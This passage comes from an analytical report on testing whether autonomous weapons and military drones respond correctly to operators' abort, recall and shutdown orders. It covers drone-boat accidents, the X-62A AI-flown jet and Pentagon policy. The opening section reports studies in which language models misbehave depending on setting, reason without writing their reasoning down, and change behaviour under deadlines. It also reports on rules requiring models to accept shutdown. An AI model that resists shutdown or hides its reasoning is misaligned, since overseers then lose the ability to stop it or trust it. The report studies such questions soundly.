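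Small details of the setting also affected behavior. Claude Sonnet 4, the model that played in Payne's games, misbehaved more when the story gave the AI a name other than Claude. A military agent would very likely have its own name and role.

Kutasov and colleagues say that their tests cannot rule out harmful behaviour in other situations, and that the methods may work less well on more capable models. They also didn't test the case most relevant here, in which an operator calls off a lawful task halfway through. A model that refuses an unethical task is following its training, but a model ordered to abort may have to abandon a task that it was trained to complete.

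Seven months later, in *Interpretability team priorities update*, Jack Lindsey (2026) described the priorities of another Anthropic team, which studies the inner workings of models. Lindsey wrote that alignment training, which is meant to make models behave as their developers intend, "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

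The two accounts are compatible, because Kutasov and colleagues chose to report the techniques that carried over unusually well, while Lindsey was describing what often happens. In another success, reported in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents devised training methods against ten known faults, such as deception. The best methods also worked on a test the agents had not used, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. Since good behaviour sometimes carries over but often does not, only tests in the new setting can show whether it has.

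A model's written reasoning may not be a reliable substitute for any of that testing, because it could leave out whatever decided the model's response to an order. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2, a recent model, is much better than its predecessors at solving problems without writing its reasoning down.

### A rule that models accept shutdown

In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft of its *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, a set of rules for the company's own models. *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, 2026) reports that the code requires models to accept shutdown and to fail a task rather than work around the rules. The 37-page document is for models developed in 2027 and beyond, according to *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026). The draft states what Microsoft wants, but the company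 had not yet used it in training, so no model's behaviour can yet show whether it works.

To show that a model met the shutdown rule, testers would have to interrupt it early in a task and just before the end, with and without a deadline, and when stopping would make the task fail. They should vary the wording of the order and use situations that the developer did not use in training. They would also need flight records or similar evidence to check whether the machine stopped and stayed stopped, since the model's own report could be wrong.

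Such tests would also need many trials. If a model accepted 300 shutdown orders out of 300, testers could rule out a failure rate above about 1 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. Ruling out a rate above one in a thousand would take about 3,000 orders with no refusals. Both results would apply only to the version tested and to conditions like those in the test. Even 3,000 trials without time pressure would not have revealed a change like the one GPT-5.2 showed under a deadline.

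Shutdown is also the order that depends least on the model. A kill switch can cut the motors whatever the model does, and many autopilots can fly a drone home on a direct command. An operator cannot bypass the model when retasking a weapon, because only the model can work out which parts of the old order still apply, and a weapon that passed every shutdown test could still get this wrong.

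## Two US test programmes and what testing can reveal

The simplest way to find out how a machine responds to an order is to give it that order in a test. In 2025 the US Navy learned, mostly by accident, that some of its drone boats would stop, and another would speed off, against their crews' wishes. The US Air Force had already let machine-learning software fly a fighter jet, with pilots on board who could switch the software off. None of these vehicles carried live weapons in the tests, so they were not autonomous weapons in the sense used here. But armed vehicles will use similar software and controls, and their testers will face the same difficulties.

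### Boats that idled

In May 2025 the Navy tried to launch 30 drone boats in one exercise. The boats relied on Lattice, software from the American company Anduril that can direct many uncrewed vehicles at once. According to a Wall Street Journal investigation excerpted in Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*, boats rejected their inputs and automatically idled, which made them a potential hazard to the other vessels in the exercise. The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches* reports that more than a dozen idled. Military personnel towed them ashore overnight, finishing at nine the next morning.

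Idling is a common fail-safe and a sensible one for a single boat in empty water, but in a crowded exercise a stopped boat becomes an obstacle. The crews evidently did not expect so many boats to stop at once, and the night of towing suggests that they could not restart them at sea. To predict what would happen, they needed to know which inputs a boat would reject and what it would take to restart it.

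Four sailors used a normally routine follow-up report to complain of "continuous operational security violations, safety violations" and said that Anduril's representatives had misguided the military. They warned that people could be killed unless the software configuration was corrected and vetted immediately. Their warning is the main clue to the cause, and it points to the software's configuration. The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely.

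Anduril answered in a blog post, "We do fail … a lot," and added that the reported failures were a "tiny fraction" of thousands of tests. After two of its Altius drones crashed in Air Force tests that November, a spokesperson called test failures "natural – and intentional", according to Reuters' *U.S. defence firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes*. Anduril's chief executive, Brian Schimpf, told Semafor that people resented the company for disrupting the industry and were looking for ways to knock it down.

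Anduril has a point, because testers who never see a failure probably aren't testing hard enough. But a low failure rate does not address the sailors' objections, which were about what the company had told them and the danger to people nearby. Testers can defend provoking failures much more easily when the crew know what might go wrong and can stay clear.

### The boat on the tow line

On 23 June, support boats were towing drone boats out of Channel Islands Harbor in California. The test was part of Replicator, a Pentagon programme to acquire thousands of drones, and the boats used software from either Anduril or another contractor, L3Harris. The fullest account is in Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, excerpted in Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled* (2026). The crews had left the drone boats' engines in neutral and their autonomy mode off, planning to turn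 it on only when they were well out to sea.

One boat running L3Harris's software was under tow when its autonomy mode came on and it lurched forward. In that mode it had to stay 80 metres from everything else, which is a reasonable rule at sea, but it could not keep that distance on a shorter tow line. It sped up, slowed down and swung from side to side in front of the towboat. The towboat capsized, throwing its captain into the water. The drone boat then turned back and came towards the towboat at speed, for reasons that Manson says remain unclear. Another captain drove between the two, and a third towboat picked up the captain in the water, who had no serious injuries. The episode took three minutes. The towboat's captain, the person closest to the problem, had no means of controlling the drone boat.

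The Navy told DefenseScoop (*Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*) that the boat had received "an inadvertent command that turned the engine on", but did not say whether a person or a technical malfunction was responsible. According to Manson, a safety investigation found that someone on the dock had accidentally sent a message that released the lock on autonomy mode. An anonymous source told Reuters that human error had combined with software failures, including failed communication between the boat's own systems and outside autonomy software.

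These explanations fit together reasonably well. Releasing the lock may not have been enough to switch on autonomy mode, and Manson says only that the mode "had somehow turned on". Failed communication between the two sets of software could explain how, although this rests on one anonymous source. L3Harris said that the person who caused the problem did not work for the company.

Engineers later added a physical button to block accidental commands and made each boat display its mode prominently. Such a display would have shown the towboat's captain that the drone boat was in autonomy mode, but not that it was about to try to get 80 metres away. A crew has to learn about that behaviour beforehand.

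### The July collision

The following month, the Navy held a test off California to showcase the Pentagon's leading drone boats. One, built by Saronic, stalled. While officials were trying to fix a software problem, a second boat, built by BlackSea Technologies, ran into the stalled boat's starboard side, Reuters reported. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) describes a video in which the moving boat hits a wave, rides up over the other's foredeck and appears to continue on its course.

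Reuters' source also blamed this accident on human error and software failures, including the failed communication between onboard and outside software. The Navy and both manufacturers declined to comment. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit then paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris but did not explain why, so the pause does not establish that L3Harris's software caused the collision.

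The officials were busy with the stopped boat, but the danger came from one that was still moving. Reuters does not report whether anyone ordered the second boat to stop or turn. If someone did, either the order came too late or the boat did not act on it. If nobody did, the crew may have assumed that the boat would avoid an obstacle on its own. A test report would need to distinguish these cases, because faster communications would help with a late order but not with a mistaken assumption.

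### From simulator to fighter jet

The X-62A VISTA is a two-seat F-16 modified to imitate the handling of other aircraft and to fly under software control. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, used it in its Air Combat Evolution programme, which began in 2019. In August 2020 software defeated an experienced F-16 pilot in a simulator. In December 2022 software from three companies and a Johns Hopkins University laboratory flew the X-62A, according to DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023).

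The software learned to dogfight by running "billions" of simulations, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Shield AI, one of the companies, writes in *Autonomy for the World* that its engineers tested the software in a detailed simulation, then connected it to real aircraft hardware on the ground, before letting it fly under supervision. They expected it to win more than 90 per cent of engagements when attacking and to lose fewer than 10 per cent when defending. It also had to stay above 10,000 feet and at least 1,000 feet from other aircraft.

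The team also increased the difficulty gradually in the air. According to *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024), the software flew defensive manoeuvres before offensive ones. In September 2023 it fought a crewed F-16 with simulated weapons, and the two jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour. If that was their closing speed, they were just over a second from colliding.

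DARPA reported no major problems but "some differences" between simulation and flight. In an example from Shield AI, its software had scored well enough in simulation to fly, but the pilots on board found that it closed in too aggressively when taking a gunshot, so the engineers added a limit on closing speed based on the distance to the target. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, says in KSL's *An AI-controlled fighter jet took the Air Force leader for a historic ride* that "It's all guesswork" until you actually fly.

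### What the safety pilots could switch off

The experimental software ran alongside the F-16's original flight computer. Calspan (2022), a company that worked on the aircraft, explains that either the safety pilot or the aircraft could disengage the test system. The aircraft did so through "safety trips". A separate monitor, proven in the late 1990s, tracks more than 200 limits. When the jet approaches one, the monitor disconnects the experimental software, steadies the aircraft and gives the pilot control.

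Even this well-tested fail-safe can alarm the people it protects. "You have to almost take a breath for a second," Gray told The Air Current, because things still look bad at first and then slowly improve. Gray called the experience "disconcerting" but said that the trips protect the aircraft very well. A test pilot who knows that a recovery starts this way can wait, but someone who had heard only that the aircraft makes itself safe might well think the fail-safe had broken.

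The pilots did not have to use the safety switch during the dogfights. That is a good sign about the software's flying, but it means the tests did not show what happens when a pilot switches the software off mid-dogfight.

A later series of flights tested whether a gentler kind of protection could be defeated. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that mixes the pilot's commands with those of a backup manoeuvre, usually a level turn away from the danger. The system continually predicts what would happen if the manoeuvre began immediately, and calculates h, the smallest margin the aircraft would have before breaking a limit. The backup's share of the controls is e^(−βh), and the pilot has the rest. A smaller β makes the system step in earlier.

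If β is 0.002 per foot, for example, the backup has 14 per cent of the control at 1,000 feet from the limit, 55 per cent at 300 feet and all of it at the limit. Suppose the pilot pulls for 3 g, three times the normal force of gravity, while the backup manoeuvre calls for 1 g. The system would command about 2.7 g at 1,000 feet from the limit and 1.9 g at 300 feet from it. The same stick movement therefore has a different effect depending on how close the aircraft is to a boundary that the pilot may not be able to see.

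In September 2024 a human pilot flew 14 tests of the system over five flights. In some, the pilot tried to exceed limits on altitude, position or g-force. Singletary and colleagues count all 14 tests as successes. In the g-force test, the aircraft exceeded its limits by fractions of a g because it takes a moment to respond to each command. The researchers' mathematical guarantee applies to a simplified model of the aircraft flying without wind, so flight tests were needed to check it.

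The same system can supervise software instead of a pilot, which makes it attractive for uncrewed aircraft, but it would complicate interventions. If an operator recalled a drone and the shortest way home crossed a protected boundary, the system would gradually override the recall as the drone approached the boundary. An operator who did not know about the boundary could mistake this for disobedience.

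### Overnight software and pilots' trust

The programme made 21 flights between December 2022 and September 2023, DefenseScoop (2024) reported. Over that period, the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. Engineers often made changes overnight and uploaded them while the jet was taxiing or in the air, according to Aerospace America. They also swapped in different software versions. AFRL, the Air Force's research laboratory, reported that engineers switched between two programmes' software in minutes, and that pilots sometimes tested both within hours.

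Fast software changes let engineers fix what pilots disliked before the next flight, but they also make pilots' knowledge of the software go out of date sooner. A pilot who learned on Monday that it closed in too fast could be wrong by Tuesday. The team limited this problem by leaving the safety trips unchanged, so what pilots knew about taking back control stayed valid whichever program was flying.

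DARPA wanted to know whether pilots would trust the software enough to leave the dogfight to it while they managed the wider battle. Researchers at the University of Iowa put sensors in the cockpits of L-29 training jets to record pilots' physical reactions, which give clues about their trust in the software. The Test Pilot School ran a similar event in simulators in January 2023 and planned further flights in the X-62A.

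*Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft*, by Smith and Schnell, reports a DARPA-funded experiment in which pilots worked on other combat tasks while the aircraft manoeuvred, with and without a system designed to help them divide their attention. With the system, they did better at their tasks, trusted the aircraft more and had a lower mental workload. More trust is an improvement only if the pilots had trusted the aircraft too little before, because operators can also trust a system too much, as a Patriot crew appears to have done in 2003.

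*Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) describes how people usually assume at first that automation is perfect, then quickly lose confidence when it makes a mistake. One pilot in a study of a system that steers aircraft away from the ground said that a single mistake would probably make pilots turn it off. Neither the initial trust nor the loss of confidence depends much on when the automation works and when it fails. Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, who managed the DARPA programme, compared flying with the software to flying with a student, because "you don't always know what's going through the student's mind".

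### A crash below the AI pilot

On 6 April 2026 a YFQ-42A, one of the Air Force's new uncrewed fighters, crashed shortly after take-off in California. Nobody was hurt, but the aircraft was a total loss. General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026), the manufacturer's announcement, attributes the crash to an autopilot that miscalculated the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. The company changed the software, and flights resumed by 21 May.

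The autopilot is separate from the "AI pilot", the mission software that turns an operator's broad directions into manoeuvres, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft Returns to Flight with Software Fix After Crash* (2026). An order therefore passes through at least two layers of software before the aircraft moves. Even if the mission software interpreted a recall correctly, the aircraft could still crash on the way home. Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap* (2026) reports that the autopilot was newly designed for this aircraft. Flying the same mission software on the X-62A would not have exposed the fault, because that jet has its own flight controls.

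The Air Force presented the crash as "failing forward", meaning it would rather take risks in testing than in operations. That argument is stronger here than for the towed boat, because the YFQ-42A had nobody on board and the crash uncovered a specific fault that engineers could correct. But it was an expensive way to find a fault in an aircraft that had been flying since August 2025.

### Testing 240 combinations

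These programmes mostly tested whether vehicles could carry out a task. A test of intervention would ask what they do when an operator interrupts the task, and the answer could depend on at least four things:

| What varies | Possible settings |
|---|---|
| Order | Withhold fire, abort, recall, retask, shut down |
| Mission phase | Outward journey, search, attack, return |
| Link | Good, delayed, lost |
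| Operating mode | Weapon locked, approval needed for each attack, attack unless vetoed, attack freely within a set area |

Five orders, four phases, three link states and four modes make 240 combinations. Some are trivial, such as an order to withhold fire when the weapon is locked. Sending an order over a lost link is worth testing because it can show whether the weapon follows its lost-link procedure and whether the old order takes effect when the link returns.

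Trying each combination once would expose any fault that occurs every time. If Hawley's account of the F/A-18 shootdown is right, one realistic trial of the order to bring the launchers to "ready" in automatic mode would have revealed that it led to a launch. Faults that occur only sometimes are much harder to find.

If the weapon responds wrongly to a particular order with probability p, the chance that 300 independent trials all go well is (1 − p)^300, which drops to 5 per cent when p is about 1 per cent. Three hundred trials without a failure therefore put the upper limit on p at about 1 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level used earlier. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials. The approximation is less accurate for the 14 successful tests of the X-62A's protective system, where the exact limit is about 19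 per cent.

Reaching the 1 per cent limit for every combination would take 240 × 300 = 72,000 trials. At one trial every ten minutes, day and night, that would take 500 days, assuming no trial fails. A single failure in 300 trials raises the limit to about 1.6 per cent, and if engineers then change the software, the earlier successes will have come from testing an older version.

Even 72,000 trials without a failure would leave some doubt. If the weapon failed 1 per cent of the time in each of the 240 combinations, about 12 combinations would still show no failures in 300 trials. The trials must also be independent. Three hundred aborts on one calm afternoon with the same vehicle and crew are closer to one long trial than to 300 separate ones.

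Whether a test finds a fault can also depend on when the command is sent. In the earlier example based on the Fire Scout, software mishandled any command that arrived within a particular one-second window, and a command did so in about one lost link in 60. If testers sent commands at random moments, 300 trials would have a more than 99 per cent chance of triggering the fault. If an automated script always sent the command five seconds after the link failed, and the window came at eight seconds, no number of trials would find it.

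### Getting by with fewer flights

Simulation is the obvious way to do most of this work. Shield AI's software completes millions of simulated dogfights a day, so 72,000 simulated interventions would be a small job. But it is hard to know whether the real vehicle would respond as the simulated one does. For instance, if a simulator took its figure for an aircraft's weight from a faulty autopilot, both would use the same wrong weight and the tests would not reveal the error.

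Testers can check a simulator by flying a sample of the simulated trials and counting how often the results disagree. The Aviationist (2026) describes a project in which Lockheed Martin and the Test Pilot School flew missile-evasion software on the X-62A at more than 100 test points. Students at the school also gave feedback on monitoring programs that compare the software's behaviour in the air with its behaviour in simulation. Lockheed reported a strong match between the two. Even if 100 independent test points had all matched, by the rule of three the simulator could still be wrong in up to about 3 per cent of cases. Running a million more simulations would not lower that figure, because they would all contain the same simulator errors.

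Testers can also save trials by choosing combinations carefully. Twenty trials are enough to include every pair of settings, such as each order with each mode. That would catch many faults but could miss one that needs three conditions to coincide. The F/A-18 launch, for example, required an order to bring the launchers to ready, automatic mode and a track that met the computer's criteria. There are 80 ways to combine an order, a phase and a mode, and a 20-trial plan includes only a quarter of them. Eighty well-chosen trials would cover every set of three settings in the table.

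Testers could then concentrate on the combinations where a wrong response would do the most harm. For example, an abort during an attack, over a delayed link, in the mode where the weapon attacks unless the operator vetoes it, needs far more trials than a recall on the way home with the weapon locked. Running 300 trials for each of the 20 riskiest combinations and one for each of the other 220 would reduce the total from 72,000 to 6,220.

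This depends on guessing correctly which combinations are risky. The boat that capsized its towboat was in a harbour, with its engine in neutral and its autonomy mode off. Few people would have ranked that among the most dangerous situations, and the table above has no row for a vehicle under tow. Testers need to keep some trials for situations that seem safe, and to ask the people who launch, tow and refuel the vehicles what could go wrong.

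After an update, engineers can repeat only the trials that the change might affect, if they can identify them. It helps if the part that carries out the intervention does not change. The X-62A's safety trips kept their record through 100,000 lines of software changes because they ran separately from the software under test. Designers could separate an abort function in the same way and test it thoroughly once, but they would need to retest its connection to the surrounding software whenever that software changed. On the towed boat, a remote message released the lock that was supposed to keep autonomy mode off.

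### Predicting the response before giving the order

Even if all these trials showed that a weapon nearly always follows its design, its operators could still be surprised, because they may not know what the design is. Training can also test the operators. Before giving an order, each operator writes down what they expect the weapon to do and when, and how sure they are. They then give the order in a simulator or on a range and compare the result with what they wrote.

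An operator might recall a drone over a delayed link while it is searching, and predict with 90 per cent confidence that it will turn for home within five seconds and attack nothing on the way. If its programmers treated a recall as a change of route, the drone might instead turn after eight seconds and attack a radar it detects on the return flight. It would have followed its design and would pass an ordinary reliability test, even though the operator was wrong about the most important part of the prediction, that it would attack nothing.

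What instructors should do about a result depends on both the operator and the weapon:

| | Operator predicted the response | Operator did not predict it |
|---|---|---|
| Weapon followed its design | Move on to harder cases | Improve the training, the display or the design |
| Weapon departed from its design | Fix a fault that crews have learned to live with | Fix the fault and warn every crew |

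The F/A-18 shootdown seems to belong in the top right of the table and the Fire Scout flight in the bottom right. If most trained operators mispredict the same response, the designers should probably change that response, because retraining would have to correct the same misunderstanding in every new crew.

Writing the prediction down first matters because people remember poorly what they expected once they know the outcome. In *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft* (2025), for example, people who had conducted flight tests of an aircraft that can fly with or without a pilot later watched cockpit videos and flight data, and rated how much they had trusted the aircraft at each moment. Nobody had recorded their trust during the flights, so hindsight could have influenced the ratings.

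The confidence figures also help identify overconfident operators. An operator who claims to be 90 per cent sure but is right 60 per cent of the time needs to learn caution, even if the rest of the class scores lower. The rule of three applies to operators too. Someone who correctly predicts 20 responses out of 20 could still be wrong about 14 per cent of the time, and would have tried at most 20 of the 240 combinations.

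After X-62A flights, Shield AI's engineers similarly asked test pilots whether they could anticipate and understand the software's decisions, but the company gives no figures for the answers. Smith and Schnell's experiment measured task performance, trust and workload, which could all improve without pilots predicting any better how the aircraft would respond to an order. A direct experiment would train one group of operators with written predictions and another with the same number of ordinary drills, then give both groups orders that neither had practised, much like the surprise events that Hawley's team wanted in Patriot exercises. If the first group predicted the responses better, and gave more useful orders as a result, the method would be worth the extra time.

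Such an experiment should use ordinary operators, because test pilots have unusual skill and often know the engineers personally. In April 2026 airmen from an experimental Air Force unit, who were neither engineers nor test pilots, flew Anduril's YFQ-44A, a rival to the aircraft that had crashed. They were working out how to deploy and maintain such drones in a contested environment, but a unit like this could also practise predicting how the drones respond to orders.

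### Tests without an enemy

The X-62A flew with friendly pilots who respected safety distances, over a range where nobody was trying to jam it. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a paper by an Air Force test pilot, notes that the jet's tests did not include real-world sensors, contested environments or uncooperative opponents. The Air Force plans to fit a radar, which would partly address the lack of sensors. People aboard the X-62A could disconnect the software with a switch. The operator of an uncrewed fighter would have to do so over a radio link, so the X-62A's flights provide little evidence about the link on which most interventions would depend.

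Early in the war in Ukraine, Anduril sent about 40 of its Ghost reconnaissance drones there. According to Reuters, the drones struggled against Russian electronic warfare, and a person with direct knowledge said the company had misunderstood how terrain and satellite-navigation jamming could disrupt flight plans. An Anduril spokesperson replied that "everyone was having problems" with jamming, and that a new model delivered in December 2023 incorporated the lessons learned. Both accounts may be true, and both imply that the earlier tests had not prepared the drone for the war.

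An enemy also makes the statistics less reliable, because the rule of three assumes that test situations resemble those in use, and an enemy will look for situations in which the weapon fails. A weapon that responds wrongly in one situation out of a thousand has about a three-in-four chance of passing 300 random trials. If an enemy learns how to create that situation, the weapon could fail every time.

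Testers can imitate this by letting a team try to make interventions fail, much as the X-62A's pilot tried to break through its limits. The team might cut the link just after the operator sends an abort, restore it halfway through the lost-link procedure, or feed the weapon a false position during a recall. Operators should have to predict the weapon's response without knowing which method the team has chosen, because they would not know in combat either.

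## What US policy requires operators to know

US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires the armed forces to test autonomous weapons against an enemy who adapts, and to train operators to understand what the weapons can and cannot do on their own. But nobody has to check whether an operator can predict how a weapon will respond to an order, and most checks by senior officials happen before the weapon enters service.

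### Which version is in force

The latest version of the policy known to be public, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), took effect on 25 January 2023. It was the first major update since 2012, when Paul Scharre led the group that drafted the original, according to the introduction to Scharre (2023).

The directive's 2023 text may no longer be in force. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, 90 days to update the directive and ordered a review every year. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive had never had a fixed revision cycle. It is unclear whether Hegseth met the 3 September deadline. Congress may know more than the public, because a 2023 law requires the Pentagon to notify the defence committees within 30 days of changing the directive.

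Senator Ruben Gallego objected to the timetable within a week. According to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), he warned that weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire, and that an enemy might trigger an accident with a hastily fielded weapon to make an ally close its bases to US forces. In his letter, Gallego credits the 2023 directive with ensuring that autonomous weapons "allow for termination", which slightly overstates what the directive guarantees.

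### What the directive requires

The directive's central standard is that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each attack. It classes a weapon as "operator-supervised" if the operator can stop an attack before it does unacceptable damage, but an autonomous weapon without that ability can also be approved. Every weapon needs clear procedures for switching its functions on and off. The directive does not require these procedures to work at every moment after launch, and they would be useless with a drone like the V2U once it is out of contact.

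Most new autonomous weapons must pass a senior review twice, before formal development and again before fielding. Three officials have to agree each time: the under secretary for policy, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and the under secretary for either research (before development) or acquisition (before fielding). Five requirements bear on intervention:

| Requirement | Who must meet it | What the senior review checks |
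|---|---|---|
| Realistic testing against an adapting enemy | The service, with the operational test office evaluating weapons under its oversight | Test plans before development, results before fielding |
| Retesting after changes | The service, as the operational test office directs | Only whether the weapon can be reprogrammed quickly and monitoring is in place |
| Ending an attack, or asking the operator, when the weapon cannot keep within its limits | The service | The design, before development |
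| Understandable displays and clear on-off procedures | The service | The finished system, before fielding |
| Operators who understand the weapon's limits | The service, whose head certifies the training | Training and doctrine, before fielding |

The third requirement covers only a weapon that cannot complete an attack within the time, area and other constraints its commander intended. An operator may want to call off an attack that is within all those constraints, for example because a ceasefire has begun or a school bus has stopped nearby. The weapon would not break off such an attack on its own.

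The display must make clear which actions the operator has to take and which the system will do by itself. If Hawley's account of the F/A-18 shootdown is right, the Patriot controls would not have met this requirement in 2003, because nothing made it obvious to the tactical director that raising the launchers to "ready" would let the system fire.

The training requirement is the most relevant to intervention. Each service must periodically review its training to ensure that operators and commanders understand "the functioning, capabilities, and limitations of a system's autonomy", including when an enemy interferes. That understanding surely covers what an abort order does. But the service head certifies that operators have been trained, as the Patriot crews of 2003 had been, and the directive sets no test of what operators learned.

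The deputy defence secretary can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The service would still have to test the weapon and train its crews, but the three officials would not have to confirm that it had done so.

The directive does not require the Pentagon to publish the results of its reviews. Human Rights Watch (2023) cites a finding by congressional researchers that, as of 2019, no weapon was known to have gone through a review. When asked about this in January 2023, a Pentagon official would not comment on individual weapons. Congress has since required yearly reports to its defence committees on the autonomous weapons the Pentagon approves and deploys, so a few legislators receive information that the public does not.

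### Patriot would probably skip the review

Some autonomous weapons do not need the senior review. The main exemption is for operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, crewed platforms or uncrewed vehicles and are meant to attack equipment rather than people. A Patriot battery in automatic mode, protecting a base from ballistic missiles, seems to qualify.

This exemption makes sense because a missile leaves people little time to decide, and armed forces have decades of experience with such defences. But it depends on what the weapon is intended to attack, and in 2003 the Patriot system killed three aircrew who were not its intended targets. Exempt weapons must still meet the requirements for testing, displays and training, so the service that owns the weapon does most of the checking.

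The directive also excludes unarmed vehicles. It would therefore not cover the drone boats that idled, capsized a towboat and collided in 2025, even if the same software later steered armed boats.

### An update that changes the abort order

Suppose a drone searches an area for enemy radars and attacks the ones it finds. It has passed both senior reviews. If the operator presses "abort" during an attack, the drone breaks off and flies home. Its engineers notice that crews usually abort because a target turns out to be a decoy, and then have to launch another drone to finish the search. They write an update that makes the drone resume searching after an abort instead of flying home. The update doesn't change the button, the screen or the manual.

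A month later, an operator aborts an attack because a ceasefire has begun. The drone breaks off, then attacks a second radar four minutes later.

The first chance to catch the problem is a new senior review. The directive requires one if a weapon's algorithms, missions, targets, environments or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from those already approved, enough to fall outside the approval. Changing a few lines in the abort routine probably would not meet that test. Human Rights Watch complained that the policy leaves it unclear who decides whether a review is necessary. A working group can advise, but only when someone requests it.

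The answer would be clearer if the drone had previously attacked only radars picked by an operator. A modification that let it find a second target on its own would then turn it into an autonomous weapon, and the directive expressly covers such modifications.

Retesting is the second chance to notice the change. After a weapon's initial operational tests, any further change must undergo "appropriate" testing to make sure critical safety features still work. The directive does not define a critical safety feature, but an abort function should certainly count. This one could still pass, because the drone still breaks off the attack whenever the operator presses the button. Testers would notice the change only if they kept watching the drone afterwards or compared its route with the old one.

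A more technical provision should do better. The directive requires testers to identify new operating states, meaning new conditions the system can be in, and warns that changes to the "state transition matrix" may require a complete new operational test. The matrix records which states the system can move between. The update changes what triggers two of those moves:

| Move | Trigger before the update | Trigger after the update |
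|---|---|---|
| From attack to search | Target lost | Target lost, or abort order |
| From attack to flight home | Low fuel, or abort order | Low fuel |

The drone can make the same two moves after the update as before, so a matrix that records only which moves are possible would not change, and the update would pass. The provision would work only if the engineers also recorded what triggers each move.

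The directive also has a broader requirement that weapons "function as anticipated" in realistic conditions, but it does not specify by whom. The drone complies if this means the engineers, but if it means the operator, the update violates the requirement the first time an operator uses "abort" to end the mission.

The senior officials checked the display and the training before fielding, when both matched what the drone did. The services must review training "periodically", but the directive sets no interval. With a yearly review and an update every two weeks, a crew could go through 26 versions before anyone had to look at the manual again. Updates may well become more frequent. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*, reports that Pentagon guidance on "Accelerated Mission Software" took effect on 8 September. The directive also requires that AI-based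 weapons be quick to reprogram, which helps engineers correct faults but gives crews more changes to learn.

A careful service could catch this update at several points, but only if someone realised the change was important, and the people who made it thought of it as a way to save drones. A simple rule would make catching it depend less on luck by requiring the service to treat any change in how a weapon responds to an operator's order as a change to a critical safety feature, and to tell every crew before its next flight.

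### Half the test office

The Pentagon's director of operational test and evaluation makes several of these decisions. The director sets the standards for testing changes to a weapon after its initial tests, and decides when new operating states need more testing. Earlier directors criticised Patriot's crew training and the Fire Scout's control link.

In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to shrink from 94 people to 46: 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader. According to an internal review cited in his memo, the office had redundant and non-essential functions, some not required by law, that slowed the delivery of weapons to troops. The Pentagon expected to save more than $300 million a year.

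Halving the office that oversees the services' tests probably means that people outside a service look at the results less often. It does not halve the amount of testing, because the services run most of the tests themselves. A large programme would still get attention, because the law requires operational tests before full production, but a short-staffed office would let the service handle something like a software update to a small drone on its own.

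The administration still supports testing. The June memorandum ordered standard methods for testing AI used in national security within 120 days, and a plan that includes an AI test range. It assigned the methods to the defence secretary, acting through the director of the National Security Agency, and to the director of national intelligence. Good testing does not always delay weapons. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, made 13 recommendations on test policy meant to help troops get weapons sooner, according to *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025).

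For a later GAO report, auditors surveyed officials on ten AI projects, including weapons, out of more than 300. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that four officials said their project's requirements did not match the Pentagon's guidelines for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. The sample is small, and some projects were at an early stage. Still, officials who do not know whether anyone will monitor a system can hardly promise its operators that someone will notice when its behaviour changes.

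The division that teaches these guidelines had permission to hire ten people in 2023 and had filled three posts by February 2026. The Pentagon accepted the GAO's recommendation to deal with the understaffing, but had not acted on it by late October.

### A command for autonomous warfare

In a January speech quoted by NPR, Secretary Hegseth said the risks of "moving too slowly outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". In July 2026 the Pentagon set up a single manager for its uncrewed weapons and defences (Williams, 2026, *Under new management*).

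On 30 September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would become the military's twelfth combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). Oliverio (2026) writes in *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* that it is meant to make up for a purchasing system that cannot keep pace with technology. Each service will also set up its own command to feed into it (Myers and Tucker, 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*).

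Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that, under an internal memo of 30 November, the Pentagon must propose a commander to the president by 7 January 2027. The Autonomous Warfare Command is to begin operating by 1 October. A new combatant command needs legislation, but according to the memo, the defence secretary can delegate existing powers if Congress does not pass it.

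The command could improve operators' knowledge. The memo set a deadline of 4 December for directing the services on career fields in robotics. People who spent a career with autonomous weapons would have time to learn how the weapons respond when something goes wrong, unlike the Patriot soldiers whom the Army kept moving to new posts.

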